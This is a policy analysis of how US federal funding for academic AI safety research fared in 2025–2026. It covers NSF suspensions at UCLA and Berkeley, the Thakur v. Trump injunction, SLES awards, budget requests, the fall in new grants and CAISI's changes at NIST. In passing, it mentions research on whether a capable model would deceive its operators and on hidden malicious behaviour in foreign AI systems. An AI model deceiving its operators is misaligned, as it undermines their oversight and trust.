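*NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value* (Shan, 2025) breaks down the 280 NSF grants that were active at the time. The table lists them alongside the nationwide April terminations.

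| NSF directorate | Grants terminated nationally, April 2025 | Face value | Grants suspended at UCLA, July 2025 | Face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM education | 417 | $322.7 million | 3 | $0.8 million |
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 266 | $77.6 million | 22 | $8.5 million |
| Engineering | 94 | $33.5 million | 34 | $18.9 million |
| Computer science (CISE) | 85 | $44.6 million | 65 | $32.5 million |
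| Geosciences | 52 | $36.5 million | 53 | $29.2 million |
| Biology | 46 | $28.0 million | 19 | $13.9 million |
| Technology and innovation | 46 | $62.2 million | 7 | $2.0 million |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 30 | $6.4 million | 76 | $63.6 million |
| Office of the Director | 7 | $4.9 million | 1 | $0.3 million |
| All | 1,043 | $616.3 million | 280 | $169.8 million |

NSF suspended almost as many computer science grants at UCLA as it had terminated across the country in April, and the UCLA grants were worth nearly three quarters as much. CISE, NSF's computer science directorate, accounted for 23% of the grants suspended at UCLA, compared with 8% of those terminated in April, because NSF did not choose the UCLA grants by subject.

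If all of UCLA's suspended CISE grants had been for AI, the 10% to 15% that FAS attributed to trustworthy AI would be worth roughly $3 million to $5 million at face value. The true figure is probably lower, because many CISE grants are not for AI and researchers had already spent about half of UCLA's suspended NSF money. Six of the suspended UCLA grants, worth a total of $2.7 million, came from Robust Intelligence, the programme that funded Scott Niekum's alignment grant at Massachusetts. Shan does not give the six grants' titles, so they could concern anything from computer vision to alignment.

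### Thakur v. Trump and the limits of restored money

UCLA's NSF grants came back quickly because of a lawsuit over terminated grants that six University of California (UC) researchers, including Neeta Thakur of UC San Francisco, had filed two months earlier, in June 2025. On 23 June, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. It required NSF, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Endowment for the Humanities to reinstate two groups of grants held by UC researchers: those ended by form letter without a project-specific explanation, and those ended under the president's executive orders against diversity programmes. The judge thought the terminations in the second group likely violated the First Amendment.

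By 30 June, NSF was reinstating 114 awards at 45 institutions. The injunction did not help researchers with no connection to the University of California.

In a court filing, NSF (2025) argued that the order did not cover its suspensions at UCLA, because a suspension, unlike a termination, can be lifted if the university corrects the problem. NSF's original letter to UCLA had suspended the awards "until further notice" and described this as a final decision that UCLA could not appeal, though a supplementary letter had asked for a corrective plan. On 12 August, Judge Lin rejected NSF's argument and gave the government a week to comply or explain itself. Gecker (2025) pointed out in *Trump ordered to restore millions in frozen science funding to UCLA* that the ruling covered only the NSF grants. These accounted for about $90 million in unspent money, out of the $584 million. NSF had promised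 to comply if it lost, so the interruption to its grants probably lasted about three weeks.

Later that August, appeals judges refused to pause the injunction, according to *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*, a summary by Farella Braun + Martel, a law firm representing the researchers. The Department of Justice has since asked the Supreme Court, in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, to decide whether the First Amendment stops the government from considering a project's viewpoint when it awards or terminates competitive grants. A government victory would weaken the protection for research on diversity. It would matter less for a control theorist whose grant ended with a form letter, because the part of the injunction covering form-letter terminations does not depend on free speech.

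A laboratory can lose time and staff even if its grant is reinstated. NSF kept the original end dates for the awards it restored in June, so a project that had stopped on 18 April lost about ten weeks. Its professor could apply for a no-cost extension, which provides more time but no more money. Reinstating a grant in June also does not bring back a postdoc who took a company job in May. NSF's guidance covers what to do if the lead researcher has left the university in the meantime. According to the Daily Bruin (2025), Judge Lin wrote that a suspension does the same harm as a termination because research stops immediately and may go to waste, and staff and graduate students lose their jobs.

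But the length of the funding gap matters. A three-week suspension in August is unlikely to ruin a three-year project if the university keeps paying its students, but Harvard's researchers waited months for a ruling. The uncertainty can also affect decisions after the money returns. In a Berkeleyside investigation carried by Newsday, UC scientists said laboratories were avoiding taboo topics in their applications and hiring more slowly in case they had to lay people off.

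### Suspensions and holds in 2026

On 13 April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at UC Berkeley worth nearly $21 million. This time it accused the lead researchers of failing to disclose foreign funding, mostly from friendly countries such as Britain and Australia. Several of the researchers said they had received no money from the countries NSF named. Much of the $21 million had probably been spent, because many of the projects had already used most of their budgets.

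In defending the UCLA suspensions before Judge Lin, NSF had said that a university could reverse them by taking corrective action. In its letter to Berkeley, however, the agency said that opportunities to fix the problem were "not appropriate". NSF had terminated two of the 18 grants in 2025 and then restored them under the Thakur injunction. At the end of May, researchers were still working with the university's lawyers to get the suspensions lifted.

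One of the grants funded research on autonomous driving with AI. That might count as trustworthy AI if the project concerned the vehicles' reliability, but the published description is too short to tell. The other grants ranged in subject from the skin colour of poison frogs to gene editing in barley. Nothing in the coverage suggests that NSF chose them for their subjects, or that any was AI safety research in the narrow sense.

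NSF also restricted new awards at Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale, which it marked in an internal database on 9 April 2026 with the note "Future Awards to Organization on Hold". Nature's reporters found 33 stalled proposals from these universities and their collaborators. The office that finalises NSF's grants had held proposals from this group for an average of 91 days, compared with a typical ten days. About 85% of the stalled proposals were in mathematics, physical sciences and engineering, and several concerned quantum information science, which the administration says it wants to prioritise.

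The White House denied targeting the four universities. On 28 May, the day after the report appeared, NSF removed the note for Duke, Harvard and Yale, but not for Princeton, and released a few grants.

The hold mainly affected future work. Researchers with existing grants, including those at Harvard, could still draw on them, which suggests that the 2025 ruling had restored access in practice. Multi-year grants that NSF pays in annual instalments were less secure. A Yale project on predicting pandemics was still waiting for more than $2 million from the previous year, and many of its 40 team members had left. An AI safety lab with the same type of grant could also lose its staff without appearing in any list of terminations.

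### Tracing the SLES awards

The SLES programme is a practical test case because its grants were explicitly for AI safety and NSF published the first 11 projects. Five of them involved a university where NSF later took one of the actions described above. The table shows what probably happened, judging from the institution and the dates.

| First-round SLES project | NSF's action at the university | Likely effect on the award |
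|---|---|---|
| Harvard: theory of generative AI safety | Terminated about 75% of its grants in 2025; a court ruled this illegal in September | Probably terminated, then restored |
| UCLA and Illinois: safety constraints on generative models | Suspended 280 active UCLA grants on 30 July 2025; a court order followed on 12 August | UCLA's part probably suspended for about three weeks |
| Virginia Tech and Berkeley: power systems | Suspended 18 Berkeley grants in April 2026 | Probably none |
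| Pennsylvania and Berkeley: learning in unknown environments | Suspended 18 Berkeley grants in April 2026 | Probably none |
| Princeton: a supervisor for robots | Held new awards from April 2026 | None, unless an instalment was due |
| The other six projects | None of these actions | At risk only from terminations by subject |

No source discussed above names any of the 11 as terminated or suspended. This is only weak evidence that the UCLA project was spared, because Shan grouped the suspended grants by title label and by NSF programme, and published only the ten largest groups of each kind. A single SLES award would be too small a group to appear. If its title began with "Collaborative Research", as titles of shared NSF projects often do, it would be counted among the 83 suspended grants with that label and could not be identified. The list of awards attached to NSF's letter to UCLA would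 show whether the project was suspended.

A keyword search could also have flagged the UCLA and Illinois project. NSF wrote in its summary that the project would help prevent bias and discrimination in AI, and no other summary in the first round contains such language. But NSF had terminated only seven UCLA grants before July, most of them for a centre on diversity in science, so the project probably kept its grant through the spring.

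The second round has no full public list of winners. The participant list in *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) mixes grant holders with invited guests, so it can't be used to identify the winners. A poster list on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, shows one later award, to Bo Han at George Mason University for testing and repairing the software of self-driving cars. George Mason was not among the universities that NSF cut off, and no record discussed here names the award.

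Weak evidence suggests that at least one project supported by the partnership survived. GrantEngine, a commercial grant directory, lists an award from NSF and Open Philanthropy for testing methods on small autonomous vehicles, with an end date of July 2027. NSF changes the end date when it terminates a grant, so the 2027 date suggests that this one continued. But GrantEngine's copy of the record may be out of date, and a suspension would not change the end date.

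The records therefore do not establish how many SLES awards NSF terminated, suspended or restored. The best guess for the first round is two, Harvard's and UCLA's, with both later restored. These happen to be the two projects closest to AI safety in the narrow sense, so the programme may have lost time on the work that people worried about advanced AI would most want to protect. The projects were hit because of where the researchers worked, which is the best reason to doubt that the field escaped the cuts simply because officials had no objection to its subject.

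### Researchers' own accounts

None of the scientists who described losses in these news reports and court documents works on AI safety in the narrow sense. Among those who lost grants because of their research topic, Fiesler's work comes closest. The Daily Bruin (2025) spoke to Harris Hardiman-Mostow, a UCLA mathematics graduate student who does general AI research on machine learning with graphs. He thought the suspensions would slow scientific progress by discouraging collaboration between disciplines.

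This silence is some evidence that the losses were small. AI safety researchers write a lot in public, and a terminated alignment grant would have been newsworthy when the administration was calling for research on AI interpretability and control. But Nature found that researchers with stalled proposals were reluctant to talk, and none of them had known about the hold until its reporters called. A professor who got a grant back after three weeks may also have seen little reason to publicize the interruption.

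## NSF's budget and the fall in new grants

Even if none of its grants are cut, a laboratory can run out of money if its professor doesn't win new ones as the old ones expire. The president twice asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Congress refused the first request. After the second, the House Appropriations Committee proposed a much smaller cut, and the Senate's draft bill kept the budget roughly level.

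New grants fell sharply anyway. Garisto's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (Nature, August 2026) forecast about 6,100 new awards for FY2026, 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024. That implies an average of about 11,300. These figures cover all of science, and nobody has published a count for CISE, AI or AI safety.

### How NSF could ask for half the money and keep AI level

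The FY2026 budget request for NSF was $3.9 billion, 57% less than the $9.06 billion Congress provided for FY2025. It would have cut funding for NSF's computer science directorate (CISE) by 65%, according to the Congressional Research Service. NSF still listed $655 million for AI, 3% more than in FY2024.

NSF could do this because AI has no account of its own. Congress mostly sets totals for a few large accounts, and NSF divides the research money among its directorates. NSF then calculates the AI line by adding up what each directorate plans to spend on AI. NSF's budget chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* warns that these amounts may overlap with other topics. For example, a grant for defending AI systems against hackers could count as both AI and cybersecurity. The agency could therefore keep the AI line level by cutting almost everything else, which would have raised AI's share of its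 budget from 7% to 17%.

| Directorate | Total, FY2024 | Total requested, FY2026 | Change | AI, FY2024 | AI requested, FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (CISE) | $989m | $346m | −65% | $342m | $285m |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | $1,554m | $515m | −67% | $73m | $90m |
| Engineering | $741m | $185m | −75% | $78m | $83m |
| Biology | $790m | $225m | −72% | $20m | $50m |
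| Geosciences, including polar research | $1,577m | $874m | −45% | $2m | $24m |
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | $290m | $94m | −68% | $12m | $15m |
| Technology and innovation | $618m | $350m | −43% | $72m | $72m |
| STEM education | $1,154m | $288m | −75% | $35m | $35m |
| All of NSF, including smaller offices | $9,060m | $3,903m | −57% | $636m | $655m |

Under the request, CISE's own AI funding would have fallen by 17%. The largest increases in AI funding were in biology, geosciences, and mathematics and physical sciences, where a grant is more likely to use AI to study something else. If trustworthy AI had kept the 10% to 15% share of CISE's AI funding that FAS estimated, its funding would have dropped from $34–51 million to about $28–43 million. NSF listed explainability and robustness among the AI topics it would support, so the request did not rule out safety research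 in the broad sense.

The request would have cut funding for the rest of computer science by 90%. CISE's total minus its AI money was $647 million in FY2024 and $62 million in the request. If all of that had gone to grants of about $600,000, the size of Scott Niekum's alignment award, it would have paid for roughly 1,080 grants in FY2024 and 100 under the request.

This cut would have affected some AI safety researchers. Many SLES investigators come from formal methods and control theory, where a proposal may have nothing to do with AI. Many would probably have rewritten their proposals to emphasise AI, which could have left less money for established AI researchers even if the AI budget line stayed level.

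### What Congress did with the two requests

For FY2026, the Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion for NSF and the House committee $7.0 billion. The president signed the final law on 23 January 2026, according to FAS's *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026). It gave NSF $8.75 billion, less than 1% below the $8.83 billion available the year before. (The FY2025 figure is lower than the $9.06 billion Congress passed because the president cancelled $234 million for construction.)

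Congress kept the main research account at $7.18 billion but cut STEM education by 20%. It also accepted the administration's figure for the account that pays NSF's own staff, including those who award grants. That account fell 21%, from $448 million to $355 million.

In April, the administration again tried to cut NSF's budget. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF requested $3.96 billion in annual funding, 55% less than the year before, plus a separate $900 million for an Antarctic research ship. CISE would get $346.27 million and AI $655.23 million, the same amounts as in the previous request. This time NSF also proposed closing its social science directorate.

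Joel Widder, a long-time advocate for NSF, wrote in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that the request would also reduce the share of proposals the agency funds from 19% to 7%.

On 13 May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to approve $7 billion for NSF in FY2027, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). That would be a 20% cut. The Senate's draft, released in mid-November, would provide about $8.83 billion, slightly more than in FY2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

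Congress had not settled the difference when FY2027 began. In September it passed a stopgap law to fund the government until 11 December. Smith (2026) described the law in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* as a way to get past the midterm elections. Negotiators still had no deal on 7 December, according to *BGOV Budget* (Cohen, 2026).

### Why new grants fell anyway

The decline began in FY2025, when NSF made about 8,650 awards, the fewest since 1985 (Ross 2026, *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*). NSF still spent its full appropriation that year, but in FY2026 its spending fell too. By 17 September 2026, it had made 6,200 awards and committed $6.3 billion, compared with 8,600 awards and $8.1 billion at the same point a year earlier (Quinn 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). NSF did not have to return the unspent money to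 the Treasury at the end of the year, so it could still use it for later grants.

New grants fell in FY2026 mainly because NSF held back money. The agency put $1 billion of its budget into a central account that its ordinary grant programmes could not use, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Nature article. An anonymous NSF employee said most of the money was for Grand Research Challenges, a programme that would support fields such as advanced materials and AI. Neal Lane, who directed NSF under President Clinton, said that holding back so much in one year was unprecedented. An NSF spokesperson did not directly answer questions about the money.

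Earlier reports had suggested a different purpose. In June, Science's *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* described an internal memo with deep cuts to individual programmes. Its sources suspected that the savings were for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative that would give perhaps half a dozen teams up to $300 million each over six years. According to Eos, a magazine about Earth and space science, the memo told programme managers to withdraw award recommendations already in the queue and not to tell researchers about the changes. Some researchers may therefore have been waiting for grants that were no longer recommended.

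Ross's figures for FY2025 imply that the average new project was worth about $690,000. At that size, $1 billion would have paid for roughly 1,400 grants, more than half of the drop of about 2,500 between FY2025 and FY2026.

AI researchers may get some of this money back through the new programmes, but a few very large awards help different people than 1,400 ordinary grants would have. X-Labs is for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, and a professor who needs to pay two doctoral students is unlikely to lead one.

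Staff losses also slowed grant-making. NSF has lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025, according to Widder. Members of AAU, an association of major research universities, said payments were late because agencies had lost so many of the staff who handled awards. They also said some proposals that reviewers scored highly had not received grants.

The remaining staff had less time than usual to recommend new awards. The government shut down for the first 43 days of FY2026, and about three quarters of NSF's employees were unable to work (Buntz, 2025, *NSF turns 75 with its doors closed, facing a 60% budget cut*). NSF also made no awards from 4 to 12 June (Grant Witness, 2026). Staff then had to submit all their new award recommendations by 3 August. The shutdown alone took up 14% of the period between the start of the fiscal year and that deadline.

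Lost time cannot explain most of the fall. If it had been the main problem, NSF should have caught up late in the year, as it did in FY2025. Instead, the number of awards had almost stopped rising by mid-September. Scott Delaney of Grant Witness told Quinn that his contacts at NSF said it was effectively done making grants for the year.

### Paying whole grants at the start

NSF also changed how it pays for grants. It used to pay for many of them in yearly instalments, each from that year's budget. Staff say they can now rarely do this, according to Wen. NSF usually has to set aside the full cost of a new grant in its first year, and it has also been paying off the remaining instalments on older grants early. Both changes leave less money for new grants even if the total budget stays the same.

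Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and makes 100 new grants each year, each worth $1 million and paid in five yearly instalments of $200,000. In a normal year, it spends $20 million on first instalments for new grants and $80 million on instalments for grants from the previous four years. If the agency then has to start paying for new grants in full upfront, it still owes $80 million on the old ones that year, so the remaining $20 million pays for only 20 new grants.

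| Year | Old instalments due | Money left for new grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $80m | $20m | 100 |
| First year after | $80m | $20m | 20 |
| Second | $60m | $40m | 40 |
| Third | $40m | $60m | 60 |
| Fourth | $20m | $80m | 80 |
| Fifth | $0 | $100m | 100 |

In the fifth year the agency makes 100 new grants again, but by then it has made 200 fewer than it would have under the old system, which is two years' worth.

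Paying off the old grants early changes when those 200 new grants are lost, but not how many are lost. In this example, the old grants need another $200 million in total. If the agency pays that as quickly as it can, it makes no new grants for two years and returns to making 100 in the third.

The real drop is much smaller than the 80% in the example, since NSF already paid many grants in full. But the same effect appeared in FY2025. According to Ross, NSF spent about $8.2 billion that year but approved new projects worth about $6 billion, over 25% less than the year before. He accuses the administration of manipulating the timing of payments. NSF says it aims to make longer and larger awards, which would also reduce the number of grants a given budget can support.

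The switch does help people who get a grant. Researchers with a fully funded project do not have to worry that next year's instalment will fail to arrive, as one did for the Yale pandemic project, although NSF can still terminate or suspend the grant. If Congress keeps the budget steady, the number of new grants should also recover as the old commitments run out, but too late for a professor whose only grant ends in 2026.

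### Which fields lost most

Every NSF directorate made fewer new awards in FY2026, but the size of the drop varied widely. The table combines figures from Wen and from Zhang's *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (2026). Both had to use counts from before the fiscal year ended.

| Field | New awards in FY2026 compared with the 2021–2024 average |
|---|---|
| All of NSF (forecast) | −46% |
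| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | −89% |
| Astronomy | about −50% |
| Materials research | more than −40% |
| Chemistry | more than −30% |
| Mathematics | more than −30% |
| Physics | −13% |
| Computer science (CISE) | no published figure |
| AI across all directorates | no published figure |

The social science directorate had made only 84 new awards by August, mainly for AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Sociology, political science, economics and several other fields got none. This is the clearest evidence in the award counts that NSF protected AI while other subjects shrank. However, the directorate accounts for a very small part of NSF's AI budget, and the counts do not show whether any of the AI awards concerned safety.

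CISE also announced $100 million for five new and continuing National AI Research Institutes and their central hub. In a letter to computer scientists, NSF presented this as support for the White House AI Action Plan. The areas it mentioned included materials discovery, human-AI collaboration and STEM education, so the announcement is better evidence of a preference for AI than of one for AI safety.

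CISE also appears to have lost funding before any of the proposed cuts could take effect. Its budget fell about 6%, from $989 million in FY2024 to a planned $933 million in FY2025, even though Congress had not reduced NSF's research account. The budgets for engineering, biology, and mathematics and physical sciences each changed by less than 1%, while the social science directorate lost proportionally more than CISE. These figures cover all of CISE's spending, including payments on existing grants, so they do not show how many new computer science grants NSF made. They do suggest that official enthusiasm for AI did not protect the directorate that funds most academic AI research.

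### The 15% cap on indirect costs

NSF also tried to cap indirect costs at 15%, which could have hurt AI laboratories. In the earlier example of an $800,000 grant, the project would still get $533,000, but the university's payment for indirect costs would fall from $267,000 to $80,000. The university would have to find the other $187,000 elsewhere or spend less.

The best argument for a cap is that NSF could use the savings to fund more research. The project would cost the agency $613,000 instead of $800,000, so the same budget could support about 30% more projects of that size. But this works only if universities can absorb the loss. Those that can't might close shared facilities or hire fewer professors, which would hurt AI safety groups along with other researchers.

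A federal court had struck down the cap, so this money was not lost and the cap does not explain the fall in new grants. The administration may still find another way to lower indirect cost rates. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has proposed a wider rule on federal grants that would give political appointees more control over them. The September stopgap law paused those changes (Kovac, *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*). The Senate's FY2027 draft would go further on indirect costs by telling agencies to keep using the rates universities negotiated for FY2024. Stand Up for Science Foundation thinks this would make it hard for OMB to impose lower rates but would not stop the rule.

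### Students, young professors and shrinking laboratories

NSF's graduate fellowships are especially useful to students who want to study AI safety, because they can choose a laboratory that has no federal grant. A fellowship covers tuition and pays $37,000 a year for three years. Zhang (2025) reported in *Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines* that NSF had awarded more than 2,000 fellowships a year since 2021 but only 1,000 in spring 2025. NSF later added 500, mostly in fields the administration favoured, according to Scientific American. AI students may have benefited, though the 500 made up for less than half of the cut.

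NSF awarded a record of nearly 2,600 Graduate Research Fellowships in 2026. It expects to award only 1,500 in 2027 (Zhang 2026, *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*). Almost 14,000 people applied in 2026, so nearly one in five succeeded. If as many apply in 2027, about one in nine will succeed. The average for 2025 to 2027 would then be just under 1,900 fellowships a year, a modest fall overall, but applicants' chances would differ greatly from one year to the next.

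NSF also reduced other funding for students and early-career researchers. In the spring of 2025, it cancelled 12 postdoctoral fellowships and 65 CAREER grants, its most prestigious awards for young professors. It funded 52 sites for undergraduate summer research that year, compared with about 200 in a normal year. These figures cover every field, and Zhang does not say how many of the people affected were computer scientists.

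Universities have responded to the uncertainty by admitting fewer doctoral students. At 55 major research universities, PhD admissions for autumn 2026 were 15% lower than a year earlier (Deng, 2026, *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence*). Admissions had also fallen substantially the year before.

This is the best available support for Gregory Allen's warning that cuts would reduce the supply of trained researchers, but the 15% figure covers all subjects. An AI professor with company funding might have admitted as many students as ever, even if a historian at the same university admitted none. The figures also do not separate the effect of NSF's decline from the effect of cuts at other agencies.

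Some laboratories have already shrunk. Bradley Moore, an oceanographer at the University of California, San Diego, let his team fall from 18 people to 12 as members left, and hired one postdoc instead of his usual four. His laboratory shrank even though he still had several federal grants and had used reserve funds to get through delays.

The clearest AI example is Peter Stone, head of the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin, who told Deng that he still applies to NSF but is increasingly seeking money from foundations and from companies such as Lockheed Martin and Honda. He needs funding for a study of how self-driving cars in a fleet could learn from each other's mistakes. This could count as trustworthy AI research in the broad sense, and a carmaker has an obvious reason to pay for it. Fewer businesses outside the AI companies have a reason to fund research on whether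 a highly capable model would deceive its operators.

Stone's experience also suggests that the federal government still supports some AI research. His work benefits from the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy initiative that uses AI for scientific discovery, and he thought some of the administration's AI programmes looked promising. But he said the overall situation made it hard to plan.

NSF supported more than 305,000 researchers, teachers, students and other people in FY2025, and the FY2027 budget request would reduce that number to about 94,000, according to the Ecological Society of America (2026).

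### How AI safety applicants fared

AI safety applicants probably did better in 2026 than most scientists who applied to NSF, but worse than they would have done in 2023. The administration's preference for AI appears in the two budget requests and in the few social science awards NSF made, and may have influenced the extra fellowships of 2025. A safety researcher could also describe a project as AI research more easily than an astronomer could.

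That advantage is smaller than it looks from the protected AI budget line. Both requests would have kept AI funding level overall, but the FY2026 request would have moved some of it from CISE to directorates that mostly apply AI to other sciences. NSF's Grand Research Challenges may also favour AI, but large awards for national priorities are a poor substitute for ordinary grants to small university groups. SLES reserved money for safety research only in FY2023 and FY2024, so by 2026 safety researchers applying to CISE's general programmes had to compete with the rest of computer science for funding.

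FAS's search found about 1,000 CISE grants a year that appeared to concern AI. If 10% to 15% of them were for trustworthy AI, that would be 100 to 150 grants. As a very rough estimate, a 13% fall, like the one in physics, would mean about 13 to 20 fewer of these grants a year, and a 46% fall, like the one across NSF, would mean about 46 to 69 fewer. Most of the lost grants would be in robustness, fairness or privacy. Far fewer would be for AI safety in the narrow sense, and groups like CHAI that rely on donors might be barely affected.

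Someone could replace this estimate with a count of the safety grants NSF made in FY2025 and FY2026 by applying FAS's method to the new awards in NSF's public database. That count would leave out researchers who applied and failed, so a fall in safety grants could mean that NSF had rejected more proposals, or that researchers had stopped applying to NSF and applied elsewhere. NSF would have to publish success rates for safety proposals to show which had happened.

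The next awards may also look different. On 17 August 2026, NSF announced 12 funding calls worth over $1.5 billion for research across science and engineering. They offer long awards for ambitious projects and quick, short grants for testing new ideas. The short grants could suit AI safety researchers, who often study models that companies replace within months. But the calls came out two weeks after the deadline for FY2026 recommendations, so they could not have increased that year's total. The number of grants they lead to will depend partly on the FY2027 budget, which Congress has yet to pass.

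## Federal money for AI safety at NIST and in the AI Forge programme

Two federal efforts besides NSF's ordinary grants matter to academic AI safety research. NIST develops methods for testing AI systems and houses CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF launched in June 2026, is meant to pay university teams to study interpretability, control and robustness.

Congress rejected most of the cut proposed for NIST's laboratories, but the White House took closer control of CAISI and restricted what it could publish. AI Forge's topics are closer to AI safety in the narrow sense than those of most SLES projects were, but the programme's purpose is national security. DARPA and NSF had apparently announced no awards by early December 2026.

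### What universities get from NIST

NIST's main contribution to AI safety is shared measurement methods, which university researchers can use without receiving any of its money. Two laboratories can test the same AI model and report different scores because they worded the questions differently or ran the test a different number of times. A guide on NIST's AI news page advises evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model to analyse their results. The choice affects the uncertainty attached to even a simple score. If an AI model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, 70% describes its performance on those questions. If those questions were drawn at random from a much larger set, 70% is also an estimate of its performance on the whole set, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

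NIST can also keep test questions secret. Developers often train models on internet text, which may include the answers to public tests. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform that grades models on data reserved for testing (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

NIST provides some of its help through research partnerships. It runs an AI consortium with six task groups on measurement and evaluation, and CAISI has a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and data, but it can't pay its partner.

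NIST has also helped to fund academic centres, most clearly TRAILS, the trustworthy AI institute that received $20 million from NSF and NIST in 2023. In December 2025, NIST announced two AI centres, one to raise manufacturing productivity and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Neither centre's main subject is AI safety, even in the broad sense. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, operates both and has university partners (MITRE, 2025).

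Nobody has published a total for what NIST pays universities to do AI safety research, so the effect of a NIST cut on university research groups is harder to estimate than that of an NSF cut. Much of the effect would come from losing methods, data and colleagues.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

In February 2025, the AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up under President Biden, lost its leader, and its staff were left out of the international AI summit in Paris. Soon afterwards, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including all its probationary employees (mostly recent hires). The planned cuts included 74 postdocs and more than half the staff of NIST's semiconductor programme. Axios wrote that the cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute.

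The 497 figure came from a plan, so it does not show how many people NIST actually dismissed or how many of them worked on AI safety. The institute survived in some form. The planned loss of 74 postdocs would have harmed academic science most directly, because these early-career researchers may go on to university jobs, but they worked across NIST, not only on AI.

When the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security (ExecutiveGov). The centre stayed within NIST and became the AI industry's main point of contact with the government.

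The centre's new mission kept some AI safety work in the narrow sense. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current official page, lists voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluations of risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also covers hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems. But the centre is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", which may leave little room for studying dangers that only more capable systems would pose. The page does not mention fairness, and it directs the centre to oppose foreign regulation that the US considers burdensome.

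CAISI seemed to be gaining influence in May 2026, when Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the main role in testing AI for cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These agencies were to develop a classified testing process and a voluntary arrangement for companies to share models up to 30 days before release.

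The order did not mention CAISI. It gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in developing the classified tests, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said CAISI had been told to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order.

Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the decision to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

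There is a reasonable case for withholding some results, since a detailed report on how a model helped someone break into a computer system might help an attacker do the same. But university researchers rarely get early access to companies' models, so they can learn things from a public government evaluation that they can't find out themselves. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a similar argument in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He supported a role for the National Security Agency but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because open findings help later researchers.

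CAISI's leadership was also unstable. Collin Burns was asked to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within about three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took charge temporarily.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. By November, the centre still had no permanent leader, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

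The centre has continued some of its public work since the Journal reported the pause. Its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after that report. The centre is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a person to carry out a task. University researchers may still get useful methods from the centre, but fewer results on the strongest American models.

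CAISI was renamed again in autumn 2026, when the administration adopted "super intelligence" as a general term for AI. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name does not mean that the centre studies only systems more capable than people. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page likewise covers the agency's AI research in general.

### Why NIST's budget rose while its laboratories lost money

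The FY2026 budget request would have cut NIST by 28%, from $1,157 million to $832 million. Congress instead provided $1,847 million. Most of the increase was for earmarks, which are projects that members of Congress choose for particular places or institutions.

The table uses NIST's own figures, in millions of dollars, from Gates and Szakal's March 2026 presentation, *NIST Budget Update*, and their June update of the same title.

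| Part of NIST's budget | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Help for manufacturers | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Buildings and maintenance | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 832.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

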